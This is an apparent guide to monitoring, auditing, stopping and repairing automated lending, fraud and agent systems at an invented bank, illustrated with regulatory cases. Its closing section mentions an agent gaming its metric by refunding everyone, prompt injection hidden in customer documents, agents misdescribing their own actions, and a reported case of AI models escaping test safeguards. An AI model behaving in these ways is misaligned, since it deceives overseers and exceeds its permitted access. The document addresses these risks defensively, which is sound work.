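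Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. If the bank follows 40 inputs in five groups and each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms a month. Staff who investigate that many may stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring the same alarm two months running would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about one every four years if the months are independent, but would delay every real alarm by a month.

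Raising alarm limits also makes changes slower to detect and easier to miss. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, raising the alarm limit for fraud from 3 to 4 increased the average delay from 18 to 35 batches of payments, and a limit of 5 missed one change in five. The bank should therefore keep sensitive limits for the few indicators that would reveal the costliest faults, and review the rest monthly.

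According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that monitoring could cover both average performance and rare events that would cause serious harm. For example, a single loan above the £12,000 cap should raise an alarm, whatever the monthly figures are.

### Approving some applicants at random

None of these indicators covers outcomes for people the bank refuses. If the model starts refusing good customers, defaults may fall and the system will seem to have improved. The design review considered a one-off experiment with applicants who had missed payments. A bank can also approve a small random share of declined applicants every year to keep checking its refusals.

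| Estimated chance of default | Declined applicants a year | Share approved | Loans | Expected defaults | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% (average 14%) | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 28 | £65,000 |
| 20% to 35% (average 25%) | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 25 | £105,000 |

The programme costs about £170,000 a year. Each loan in the first row represents 50 declined applicants and each loan in the second represents 200, so the system must log the probability of selection. If the first group's true default rate were 7%, the bank would see about 14 defaults instead of 28, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The bank would then know that it had been turning away 10,000 people a year whose loans would have earned £138 each, or about £1.4 million in total.

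About 53 of the 300 borrowers would default, and some would be worse off than if the bank had refused them. These applicants only asked for a loan and, unlike participants in medical research, did not agree to take part in an experiment. But about 247 people would get loans they could repay, and refusing everyone because of an untested belief also does harm, especially to groups that past data cover poorly.

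The case is good near the cut-off and gets weaker as the expected risk rises. The bank should exclude anyone who fails the affordability check or shows signs of vulnerability, tell applicants that chance may play a part, and waive collection charges if they default. It could also offer smaller loans, but people may repay smaller loans more reliably, which would make the results less useful. Someone outside the lending team should be able to end the programme if defaults run well above the expected number.

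Random release is easier to justify for card payments, because the bank can let through a few small payments it would otherwise have blocked, bear any loss itself, and learn the outcome within weeks.

### Feedback loops and fraudsters who adapt

A system's decisions can change the data it later relies on. Suppose a customer owes £1,500 on a card with a £3,000 limit, and the model cuts the limit to £2,000. The customer now uses 75% of the limit instead of 50%. Many models treat heavy use as a sign of risk, so the model may cut the limit again next month, although the customer has done nothing new. The bank can look for customers whose limits fell twice without any new borrowing or missed payment. It can also leave limits unchanged for a random group of customers as a comparison.

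Customers also learn what the model rewards. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of lenders in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank says customers realised that moving more money through their accounts raised their credit limits. The bank responded by adding other inputs. One participant at a large bank said the bank updated its models of customer behaviour every month, while another lender updated less often because it was confident in its basic assumptions about borrowers.

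Fraudsters adapt faster and more deliberately. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* estimates that fraud rings change their methods within days to weeks, and recommends resetting fraud alarms much more often than those for slower-moving uses. A fraudster can test a system with small payments, find the largest amount it lets through, and stay just below it. These payments look ordinary, so input drift may not reveal the attack. A cluster of payments just under a cut-off is a better sign, as is a sudden rise in disputes about payments the model scored as safe.

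### Retraining needs fresh approval

Retraining on recent data doesn't always restore performance lost to drift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud models' F1 scores fell by 24% to 30% over four periods. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher than one left unchanged, but they declined too. Fraud also became slightly rarer over the same periods, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach.

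Retraining a model may also change the reasons given for its decisions. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) compared SHAP explanations of fraudulent payments from month to month. The average agreement between input rankings was 0.82 with a fixed model and 0.68 with monthly retraining, where 1 means identical rankings. This was one exploratory test on a single dataset, but a lender that has to give reasons for refusals should check those reasons again after each retraining.

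The bank should treat retraining as a change that needs approval, even if the code and the list of inputs stay the same. Before approval, the model-risk team repeats the main tests from the design review and runs last month's 10,000 applications through the old and new versions. If 400 decisions change, someone should read a sample of them, paying particular attention to applicants whom only the new version would refuse, because the bank will never learn whether they would have repaid. The bank then runs the two versions side by side before switching to the new one, and keeps the old one in working order.

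A full review of every new version would be too slow for fraud models. The model-risk team can instead approve an update procedure in advance, with a fixed list of inputs, tests that each new version must pass, and a maximum share of decisions that may change. Any version outside those limits goes back to the team. If the system switches models automatically, a false alarm can replace a sound model with one that judges people unfairly. *DriftSurf* logs every change of model so that people can check later whether it was justified.

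The bank needs new baselines after each retraining, but it should also keep the original ones, because small yearly changes can add up. Suppose applicants become riskier every year by about as much as in the stability-index example. The index never rises much above 0.03 when each year is compared with the one before, but it reaches about 0.7 after five years when compared with the launch. By then, nearly half of all applicants fall in the risk range that held the riskiest fifth at launch.

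## Checking samples, stopping the system and repairing errors

Automated alarms mostly track overall figures, such as the approval rate or the number of borrowers in arrears. They can miss a fault that affects few customers or leaves these figures looking normal. To find such faults, the bank has people check a sample of finished decisions. It must then be able to stop the system quickly and repair the harm to customers.

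### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong and staff check *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no wrong decisions is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If staff find no errors in 300 decisions, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors, so (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. The limit rises to about 1.6% if staff find one error and about 2.1% if they find two.

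The formula also gives the sample that has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Reviewers don't recognise every error they see. The invented bank requires its underwriters to find at least 70% of planted errors before it releases the system, so the last column uses that figure.

| Share of decisions the fault affects | Sample needed if reviewers recognise every case | Sample needed if they recognise 70% |
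|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 8,560 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many decisions the bank makes, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a million decisions as for 10,000.

The share of decisions that staff check determines how many customers a fault is likely to harm before anyone sees a case. The invented bank's system decides about 100,000 clear cases a year. Underwriters check a random 5% of them, or about 14 a day, which costs £125,000 a year. Each affected customer has a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample, so after 59 affected customers there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, however common the fault is. A fault that affects 0.5% of decisions will reach 59 customers in about six weeks, and one that affects 0.05% will take 14 months.

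Checking 10% instead would cut the number of people affected by each fault from 59 to 29 and cost another £125,000 a year. If everyone affected is a good customer whom the bank turned away, reducing the number by 30 saves £18,000 per fault, which doesn't justify the larger sample. The larger sample would be easy to justify if each error could cause someone to lose their home.

The bank also has to allow for chance in the number of errors its sample contains. It goes back a stage if more than 2% of the sampled decisions are wrong, which means more than eight errors in about 420 checks a month. If the true error rate is 1%, the count will exceed eight by chance about once in three years, and if it is 3%, the count will do so in about seven months out of eight.

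### Random, risk-weighted and complaint-led samples

A bank can find more errors by checking more of the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the bank can check 600 decisions, and 10% of all its decisions concern people with unusual incomes or short credit histories. Of those, 4% are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest.

| | Random sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cases checked | 60 | 400 |
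| Other cases checked | 540 | 200 |
| Errors the bank expects to find | 5 | 17 |
| Standard error of the overall error rate | 0.37 percentage points | 0.46 percentage points |
| Chance of including a new fault that affects 0.5% of the other cases | 93% | 63% |

The risk-weighted sample finds over three times as many errors, but it is worse at estimating the overall error rate and at catching faults where nobody expects them. The bank also can't report 17 errors in 600, or 2.8%, as its error rate. It has to weight each group by its share of all decisions:

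0.10 × (16 / 400) + 0.90 × (1 / 200) = 0.85%

Complaints are easy to collect, but they cover only the errors that customers notice and dislike. News Wire's *TSB overcharged business accounts for six years, FMA warns* (2026) reports that a New Zealand bank charged 7,309 business accounts a 25-cent fee that its own terms didn't allow. The regulator said customers had no practical way to check the fees. Customers who are given a loan by mistake also have little reason to complain.

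A complaint is most useful for finding other cases of the same error. If a self-employed applicant shows that the system ignored half their income, the bank should search its logs for every application with the same kind of income. It should keep the results separate from the random sample, because complaints are almost useless for estimating how common errors are.

### Reviewing without seeing the system's answer

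Reviewers who know the system's decision may accept it too readily, as the mammogram experiment described earlier suggests. The invented bank therefore hides the score, the decision and any earlier reviewer's opinion from them. It also hides what happened to the loan, because reviewers who know that a borrower defaulted will tend to think the approval was careless, even if nothing in the file pointed to trouble.

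When a reviewer disagrees with the system, a senior underwriter settles the case blind, as in parallel running. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the bank can have two underwriters separately decide the same 1,000 clear cases. If they disagree with each other on 15 cases and with the system on 18, the system disagrees with an underwriter hardly more often than a colleague would.

Two separate reviews also let the bank estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose one underwriter finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second underwriter found two-thirds of the errors the first one found, so their 10 are probably about two-thirds of all the errors. That suggests 15 errors in total, of which the underwriters found 14 and missed one. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

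Hiding the system's answer from the reviewer doesn't help if both use the same corrupted data. For perhaps one file in five, the reviewer should check the data against the payslip, the bank statement and the credit bureau's original record, and repeat any calculation by hand.

### Four failures in ordinary software

Regulators have documented several faults that simple checks could have exposed much sooner. The four below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank; the *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo from the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016) from ASIC, which regulates Australian financial firms; and the CFPB's order (2025) against the credit bureau Equifax.

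| | Starling Bank | Wells Fargo | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Checking customers against a sanctions list | Deciding who qualified for easier mortgage terms | Working out who could afford an overdraft | Calculating credit scores |
| Cause | A wrong setting limited the check to people with UK citizenship or residence | Formulas overstated lawyers' fees | A programming error set some customers' housing costs to $0 | Test code in the live system used a fixed date instead of the current one |
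| Duration | July 2017 to January 2023 | At least 2011 to April 2018 | July 2011 to September 2015 | 17 March to 8 April 2022 |
| People affected | At least one sanctioned person opened an account | About 3,200 mortgage accounts | 9,577 wrongly approved; 1,152 given too high a limit | Over 600,000 with scores at least 10 points too low |
| How it came to light | A review by the bank's second line of defence | The bank noticed in 2013 but misjudged the harm; in 2018 it found that its repair had failed | An internal review, after surveillance by ASIC | Not explained in the CFPB's findings |
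| Check that could have found it sooner | Regular tests with names from the list | Recalculating refusals from the lawyers' actual bills | Comparing a random sample with the application forms | Scoring the same people before and after the software change |

Random sampling would have worked well at Commonwealth Bank. The bank reported that the error affected about 11,000 customers, less than 2% of the total for personal overdrafts (Commonwealth Bank, 2016). If the share was between 1% and 2%, a random sample of 150 to 300 would very probably have included at least one of them. To spot the error, the reviewer would have needed to compare the housing costs on the form with the $0 in the calculator. The bank also approved some people whose declared expenses exceeded their declared income, and a one-line rule could have caught these cases.

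Checking a random sample of Starling's customers would have been almost useless, because hardly any of them are under sanctions. A planted test customer with a name picked at random from the sanctions list would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault immediately, because the system compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. Starling had no formal way of testing the system and no reports on the number of alerts, although the system produced none for individual customers in the last seven months. The FCA had even written to Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening only against people with known links to the UK.

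Wells Fargo's staff noticed the problem more than four years before the bank fixed it. The CFPB found that the bank reviewed the error, concluded that it hadn't stopped anyone from getting easier terms, and tried to correct the calculation. The bank could have tested that conclusion by recalculating a few hundred refusals from the original bills. Doing the same after the attempted correction could have shown that it had failed. A person should recalculate every refusal that could lead to foreclosure before the bank takes the home, however few other decisions the bank samples.

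Equifax later analysed how far its scores had shifted and found that 139,000 people had lost 25 points or more. It could have run the same analysis on stored files before releasing the new code. A lender that bought the scores couldn't have inspected the code, but it might have noticed an unexplained fall in its applicants' average score.

None of these four faults came from a model learning the wrong thing. Even at Equifax, ordinary code gave the wrong inputs to the scoring models. But a learned model depends on the same kinds of settings, formulas and data feeds, so the same checks apply.

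Errors are harder to confirm in learned models. One customer with housing costs of $0 was enough to prove that Commonwealth Bank's calculator was broken, but a learned model is meant to be right only on average, so a bad loan proves very little. A bank has to compare groups of similar cases, and it may never find a faulty line of code.

### When a model copies earlier decisions

The case of the student lender Earnest is closer to a failure of a learned model. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). In the press release, the office blames the use of AI, but in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, it attributes much of the alleged harm to rules and decisions that people made. Earnest denies the allegations.

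Until September 2017, Earnest scored applicants partly on the average default rate of their college's former students. People had chosen this input and its weight, and the office alleges that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also had a fixed rule of refusing applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent US residents). Underwriters could override the model until 2018, and there was no set practice for recording why they did so.

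The office alleges that Earnest then designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier decisions. Blind re-review is a poor check on such a model because underwriters who share the assumptions behind the old decisions will agree with it, and the bank will mistake their agreement for accuracy. Comparing approval rates by group, with and without each input, would have been a better test. The office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects. The office discovered the problems through its own investigation, and the settlement does not state how many people were affected.

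Earnest must now test its models and its fixed refusal rules every year. It must also identify events that require extra tests, which may include a new or updated model, a change in regulatory guidance, or a credible complaint from an employee. Employees must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. When a bank removes its underwriters, it loses their chance to object, and these reports partly restore it.

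### Who may stop the system, and when

Checking samples helps only if someone acts on the results. At Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, software gave each group of suspicious events a risk score. The SEC, which regulates American brokers, said the threshold for sending a group to investigators was 20 points. Private Banker International reports that internal analysis had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports, yet Merrill didn't review them. The SEC's findings cover the period to September 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Merrill neither admitted nor denied them. The failure would have been the same whether people wrote the scoring rules or a program learned them.

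The invented bank therefore decides before launch which results will stop the system, who may stop it and what will take over.

| Trigger | Who may act | What stops | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version approves or refuses far more people than expected | Duty manager in lending | The new version | The previous version |
| Bureau data are missing or implausible | Data engineer on duty | Automatic decisions that use the data | Underwriters, who ask for bank statements |
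| More than 2% of a month's sample are wrong | Model-risk team | Half of the automatic decisions | Underwriters, who decide a random half of clear cases |
| Two confirmed loans to impostors with the same pattern | Any senior underwriter | Payouts on similar applications | Underwriters, who phone the applicants |
| A serious fault with no known cause | Head of personal lending, or a deputy | All automatic decisions | A simple scorecard for clear cases, and underwriters for the rest |

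Anyone named in the table can stop the system without asking permission, but only the model-risk team can restart it. Restarting is more restricted because a manager under pressure to lend will find it easier to restart too soon than to stop too soon. The bank shouldn't punish people for stopping the system if the alarm turns out to be false.

How certain they need to be depends on what stopping costs. If *q* is the chance that the fault is real, *L* is the daily loss from leaving the system running with the fault, and *C* is the daily cost of stopping it, they should stop it when

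*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the bank suspects a fault that would make the system wrongly refuse 27 good customers a day, about 10% of its 274 automatic decisions. If the fault is real, the bank loses about £16,000 a day. Switching to the simple scorecard from the design review costs about £1,300 a day, because the scorecard misses more of the people who will default. The bank should therefore switch if there is more than about an 8% chance that the fault is real.

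If the bank had no scorecard ready and had to stop lending altogether, it would lose about £86,000 of profit a day. Stopping would then cost more than the fault, even if staff were certain the fault was real. A fallback that loses little profit lets staff stop the system on weak evidence. The calculation leaves out harm to customers, which can justify stopping earlier.

### Stopping no more than necessary

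Stopping a faulty system can do more harm than the fault. Suppose the invented bank's card system prevents £200,000 of fraud a day but starts wrongly holding one payment in 1,000. With a million payments a day and a cost of £20 per wrong hold, the fault costs £20,000 a day, a tenth of what the bank would lose to fraud if it switched the system off. The bank would do better to shorten the holds and text the cardholders while engineers look for the cause.

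Wells Fargo's treatment of suspicious deposits is an example of a restraint that was too broad. The CFPB found that, from at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank typically froze a customer's entire account, and their other accounts, when it believed a deposit was fraudulent. It based that belief largely on an automated system that flagged accounts for employees to review. Customers couldn't reach their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank agreed to pay over $160 million to more than a million affected customers. It later began holding only the suspicious deposit when that was enough to prevent further fraud.

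A bank can apply the same principle to its own systems. It can suspend one sales channel, one group of applicants or only the larger loans. It can let approvals continue while it sends refusals to underwriters, or delay payouts for a day so that it can still cancel mistaken approvals. The software must have these options before a fault occurs, because staff cannot add them safely in a few hours.

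Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only if the new version introduced the fault. It wouldn't help if the credit bureau switched to reporting amounts in pence, since the old model and the scorecard use the same data. The bank must also restore the old model's calibration formula and cut-offs. Otherwise the system could apply the new model's formula to the old model's scores, and every probability would be slightly wrong.

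### Keeping people who can take over

The invented bank needs about nine underwriters for its everyday work: doubtful cases, applicants with missed payments, customers' requests for review, and the 5% sample. It needs about 25 to decide half of the clear cases by hand. The other 16 can do different jobs in the bank, as long as their managers agree to release them at short notice. Even 25 underwriters couldn't handle all 120,000 applications a year, so without the scorecard, the backlog would grow by more than 120 applications a day.

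Staff who no longer do the work may also get worse at it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Assessing loans is a different skill, but a bank would be unwise to assume that its underwriters won't lose it.

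Blind re-review gives underwriters practice, because they have to decide each case themselves. If the bank shares its 5,000 annual checks among all 25 underwriters, each gets 200 cases a year. The bank should also rehearse suspending the system at least twice a year, on an ordinary working day and without warning most of the staff. A rehearsal may reveal that six of the 16 reserves have left, or that nobody remembers how to order a paper bank statement.

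### Finding everyone the fault affected

Stopping the system protects future customers, but the bank still has to find the people already harmed. It can do this in five steps.

1. Describe exactly when the fault occurs, and use the logs to find the first and last decisions it could have affected.
2. Run every decision from that period again with the fault corrected, whether or not anyone complained.
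3. List each customer whose decision, price or limit changes.
4. Test the repair on cases that the old system is known to have got wrong, and then on a new random sample.
5. Look for the same mistake in other products, and for other systems that received the wrong figures.

The fifth step can add many people to the list. Wells Fargo first estimated that it had wrongly denied easier mortgage terms to 625 customers. A wider review then found a related error and raised the total to 870 (WFAE, 2018). About 545 of them lost their homes (Fortune, 2018). The CFPB later gave a figure of 3,200 accounts, but it counted differently, so that figure doesn't show how much further the total grew.

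Correcting the software may leave bad data behind. In March 2022 Equifax made a second coding error, which duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. It fixed the code on 12 April, but the CFPB found that it didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up, Equifax found another 10,000 cases dating back as far as January 2020. A bank should mark the affected records in its own archive so that it doesn't train the next model on them.

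Starling couldn't tell from its logs whom a full search would have caught, so it had to check all its customers again. It screened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts for staff to review. A separate review of almost four million past payments took 16 months and produced nearly 800,000 alerts. These checks took far more work than the original fault had saved.

A corrected version of a learned model may change some decisions for reasons unrelated to the fault. The bank should therefore rerun the stored version with only the faulty part repaired. Under its settlement, Earnest must keep records that would help with this, including the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, and the outcome of each application.

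### Putting customers right

Suppose a software update makes the invented bank's system ignore applicants' second incomes for 20 days. The bank reruns all 6,600 applications and finds that it should have approved 180 applicants it refused. Of these, 120 have since borrowed elsewhere at an extra cost of £300 each, so the bank pays them £36,000 in total. It offers the other 60 the loans they applied for, after checking that they can still afford them.

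Another 30 applicants fall so close to the cut-off that equally good versions of the model produce different decisions about them. The bank can't prove that it treated them wrongly, but the bank caused the doubt, so it should give them the same offer if they can afford the loan. The bank itself should contact everyone on the list, since people who never noticed the error won't apply for compensation.

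People who wrongly received credit need a different remedy, because demanding the money back at once would make their position worse. Commonwealth Bank wrote off about A$2.5 million in overdraft balances, an average of about A$230 for each customer its error affected, though the amounts may have varied widely. For the most serious errors, money is only a partial remedy. Wells Fargo's payments for the formula error averaged about $24,000 per account, but they did not return the homes that customers had lost.

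The bank should tell its regulator before it knows the full extent of the harm. Starling discovered the missing sanctions alerts on 30 January 2023, corrected the system on 10 February and notified the FCA on 16 February, while it was still rescreening its customers. In an earlier case, Starling found on 21 July 2022 that a faulty control had allowed back customers whom the bank had removed over financial crime concerns. Its engineers fixed the control within a day, but Starling took more than a month to tell the FCA, which later expressed disappointment at the delay. A first report can be short if it gives the known start date, the number of customers who might be affected, what the bank has stopped and when it will report again.

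## When the system is a language model or an agent

The loan model returns one number, and within two years the bank learns whether the borrower repaid. A language model returns text, and someone may have to read it closely to tell whether it is right. An agent also acts on its output, for example by refunding a charge and writing to the customer.

Suppose the invented bank adds a document reader, a language model that summarises payslips and bank statements for the underwriters who decide doubtful loans. It also adds a refund agent, which answers customers who query a card charge and can refund them.

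### Which steps still work

| Earlier step | Does it still work? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden uses | Yes | The bank also lists the tools and records the system may use |
| Choosing the level of review | Yes | The bank classifies each action an agent can take |
| Tests before launch | Partly | Staff repeat each test, because outputs vary |
| Calibration | Poorly | Stated confidence may not match accuracy |
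| Monitoring outcomes | Poorly | Many outputs have no later result to compare them with |
| Checking samples | Yes | Staff check whole tasks against the original records |
| Stopping and repairing | Yes | An agent may stop halfway through a task |

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to ask what an agent should be allowed to do, what would happen if it made a mistake and who could intervene, as well as what it is capable of. The seven questions the bank asked about its loan system cover most of these points. The answers would be different for a £10 refund and an account closure, even if the same agent can do both.

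Testing is harder because two good summaries of a bank statement can differ. The bank can have staff list the facts that matter in 300 files, such as monthly income and missed direct debits, then count how many the document reader got wrong or left out. Staff shouldn't judge a summary by how well it reads. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research systems on finance questions with checkable answers and on report writing. In English, OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote the best reports, scoring 72 out of 100, but answered only 37.5% of the checkable questions correctly. Grok-3-deepsearch scored 56 for its reports and answered 10% of the questions correctly.

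The software around a model also affects its accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 27.5% of the English questions correctly by itself and 52.5% inside DeerFlow, a program that organises the model's research and use of tools. Newer models may do better, but the bank still has to test the model and its software together.

A lender also can't rely on a language model's explanation of its own decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match what drove their answers. A refusal letter based on such an explanation could give the applicant a false reason.

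The bank should also keep scoring loans with its ordinary model for predicting loan defaults. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Prahallad (2026) found that a language model ranked borrowers in credit-card data worse than a random forest did, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.79. Adding the forest's estimate to the language model's instructions raised its AUC to 0.78, about level with the forest alone.

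### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Language models normally generate text partly at random. Developers can turn off most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, but some variation can remain. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports 480 runs of five models on financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models gave the same output every time, while a much larger one was consistent only 12.5% of the time. The test was small, with 16 runs per condition, and doesn't show that every large model varies this much. But the bank can't assume that rerunning the model will reproduce an old summary, so it has to store the summary itself.

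Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about company filings, then repeated each question eight times. On the harder of two question sets, the original answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time when all eight repeats agreed with it. A bank that sent only inconsistent answers for human review would miss these errors.

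### When stated confidence doesn't match accuracy

Developers can ask a language model how confident it is, but its answer may be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that every model tested on 300 prediction-market questions was overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned at length.

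*Op-Fed* (2025) reports smaller errors in models' confidence when they classified statements from Federal Reserve meeting transcripts. GPT-5's confidence was off by 20 points on one task and 14 on another, while the smaller GPT-5 nano's was off by 13 and 6. These models are no longer the latest, so a bank should measure this error for the version it uses.

Models also seem to rate their own answers too generously. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four possible answers to the same question. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers came from the model, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from a user. Asking a model to check its own work is therefore a poor safeguard.

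A language model's stated confidence contains some information about its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence rose strongly with accuracy, although overconfidence grew as tasks got harder. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) concludes that badly calibrated scores can still help choose cases for a person to review, especially on tasks the model already does well. The scores are least useful on tasks the model does badly, which is where a bank most needs help choosing cases.

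A bank can correct stated confidence in the same way as a loan score, but the correction may not help much. Suppose the document reader gives 95% confidence for its income figure on each of 1,600 payslips, and staff find that 1,440 of the figures are right. The bank can then correct the 95% to 90%, but all 1,600 figures still have the same score, so the score doesn't help staff choose which payslips to check.

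Wang got better results by training a simple formula on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while writing an answer. For one model, reviewing the 20% of answers that this formula rated most doubtful caught 45% of all errors. Choosing the same number of answers by the model's own judgement caught 37%, and choosing them at random caught 20%. The formula did worse when Wang applied it to a different set of questions. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank rarely has when a supplier runs the model.

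*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that a trading agent's stated confidence often determines how much it stakes. In Alpha Arena, one of the studies it covers, agents' stated confidence did not track their performance. A bank shouldn't let an agent raise its own spending limit by stating higher confidence.

### A test on sanctions alerts

Outcome testing works better when a written policy determines the right answer. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested three open models on the routine task of dismissing false alerts that a customer might be on a sanctions list. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses in advance and invented 12,200 customers, some based on people on the British and EU lists. The test's policy allowed a model to dismiss an alert only if the date of birth or the name clearly didn't match.

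The models reduced investigators' workload, sending them between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates. They wrongly dismissed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, compared with 1.8% for the rule, so all three passed the safety test.

Huyut then found a mistake in the test data. The program that generated the customers had given 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list, so the rule correctly dismissed them under the policy. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% and none of the models passed. A bank's validators should check the test labels as carefully as the system's outputs, especially when a simple rule makes mistakes it shouldn't be able to make.

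The models failed for different reasons. One treated small differences in dates as conflicts, another treated reordered or mistyped names as different names, and a third dismissed alerts even though its written reasoning supported escalating them. An even larger weakness was in the name-matching software that runs before the models. It raised no alert for 31% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so those cases never reached the models. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only after a fixed date check, and should send every doubtful name to a person.

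### How small errors build up

An agent that opens a business account might take 50 steps, such as reading the company's documents, identifying its owners and entering their details. If each step works 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 work is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.60

About 40% of the accounts would contain at least one error. To get 95% of them completely right, the agent would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

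Errors are rarely independent. If they all came from the 1% of companies with unreadable documents, 99% of accounts would be right. The calculation also treats every error as permanent, although an agent may correct a date after a form rejects it. But if the agent picks the wrong company at step 3 and nobody notices, it can carry out the other 47 steps perfectly and still open the account for the wrong customer.

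The bank should therefore sample whole tasks. If it checks 300 separate steps and finds no errors, the error rate could still be 1% per step, which would lead to errors in 40% of accounts. Finding no errors in 300 complete accounts would instead limit the plausible error rate to 1% of accounts.

An agent can also cause harm without making an error in the usual sense. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action to reach its assigned goal, and that the resulting problems can compound as it keeps working. For example, the refund agent might learn that customers stop complaining when it refunds everyone, and a bank that measured only the number of resolved complaints would see an improvement.

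### Limits on what an agent can do

The bank should give an agent access only to what its task requires. The refund agent needs to read recent card payments and issue refunds. It doesn't need to see salaries, change addresses or create new payees, so its login shouldn't allow these actions. Telling the agent not to take them isn't enough, because the model may fail to follow its instructions or may follow others hidden in a customer's message or document (prompt injection).

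Suppose the agent handles 400 queries a day and normally refunds £2,000 in total. The payment software can enforce three limits:

- £50 per refund
- £100 per customer per month, so that nobody can split a large claim into small ones
- £3,000 a day for all customers.

Without the daily limit, a fault that refunded everyone could cost £20,000 a day even if no single refund exceeded £50.

A person should approve larger refunds and anything the bank can't easily undo, such as closing an account. An employee who had to approve all 400 cases in a working day would have about a minute for each, but with only 20 to approve, they would have more than 20 minutes for each and could read the customer's message and the payment record. They shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, which may repeat the mistake they are supposed to catch.

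In November 2026, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that several large and mid-sized American banks were tightening such limits. They were restricting their own agents' logins, the systems those agents could reach and how long the agents could keep working, and were isolating test environments from live systems. The banks were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and gained access to outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

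The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, should log every action, including the records the agent opened and each command with its result. It should also log the instructions the agent received, the model version, and any human approval. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. The agent's own account is useful to compare with the log, but it may leave out or misdescribe an action.

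Stopping an agent takes more care than switching off a loan model. The refund agent may have returned the money but not yet closed the query, so an employee who takes over could refund the customer again. Staff should therefore be able to get a list of unfinished tasks from the log. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that American examiners ask banks whether they have emergency shutdown controls, who may intervene and what the backup plans are. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes similar scrutiny in Europe of agents and of banks' ability to recover from disruption.

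### When a vendor updates the model

When a bank rents a language model, the vendor may replace it with a new version, and the outputs then change even though the bank's code and instructions stay the same. The bank should rerun a fixed set of test cases before it switches to the new version. It can do this only if its contract lets it keep the old version in the meantime.

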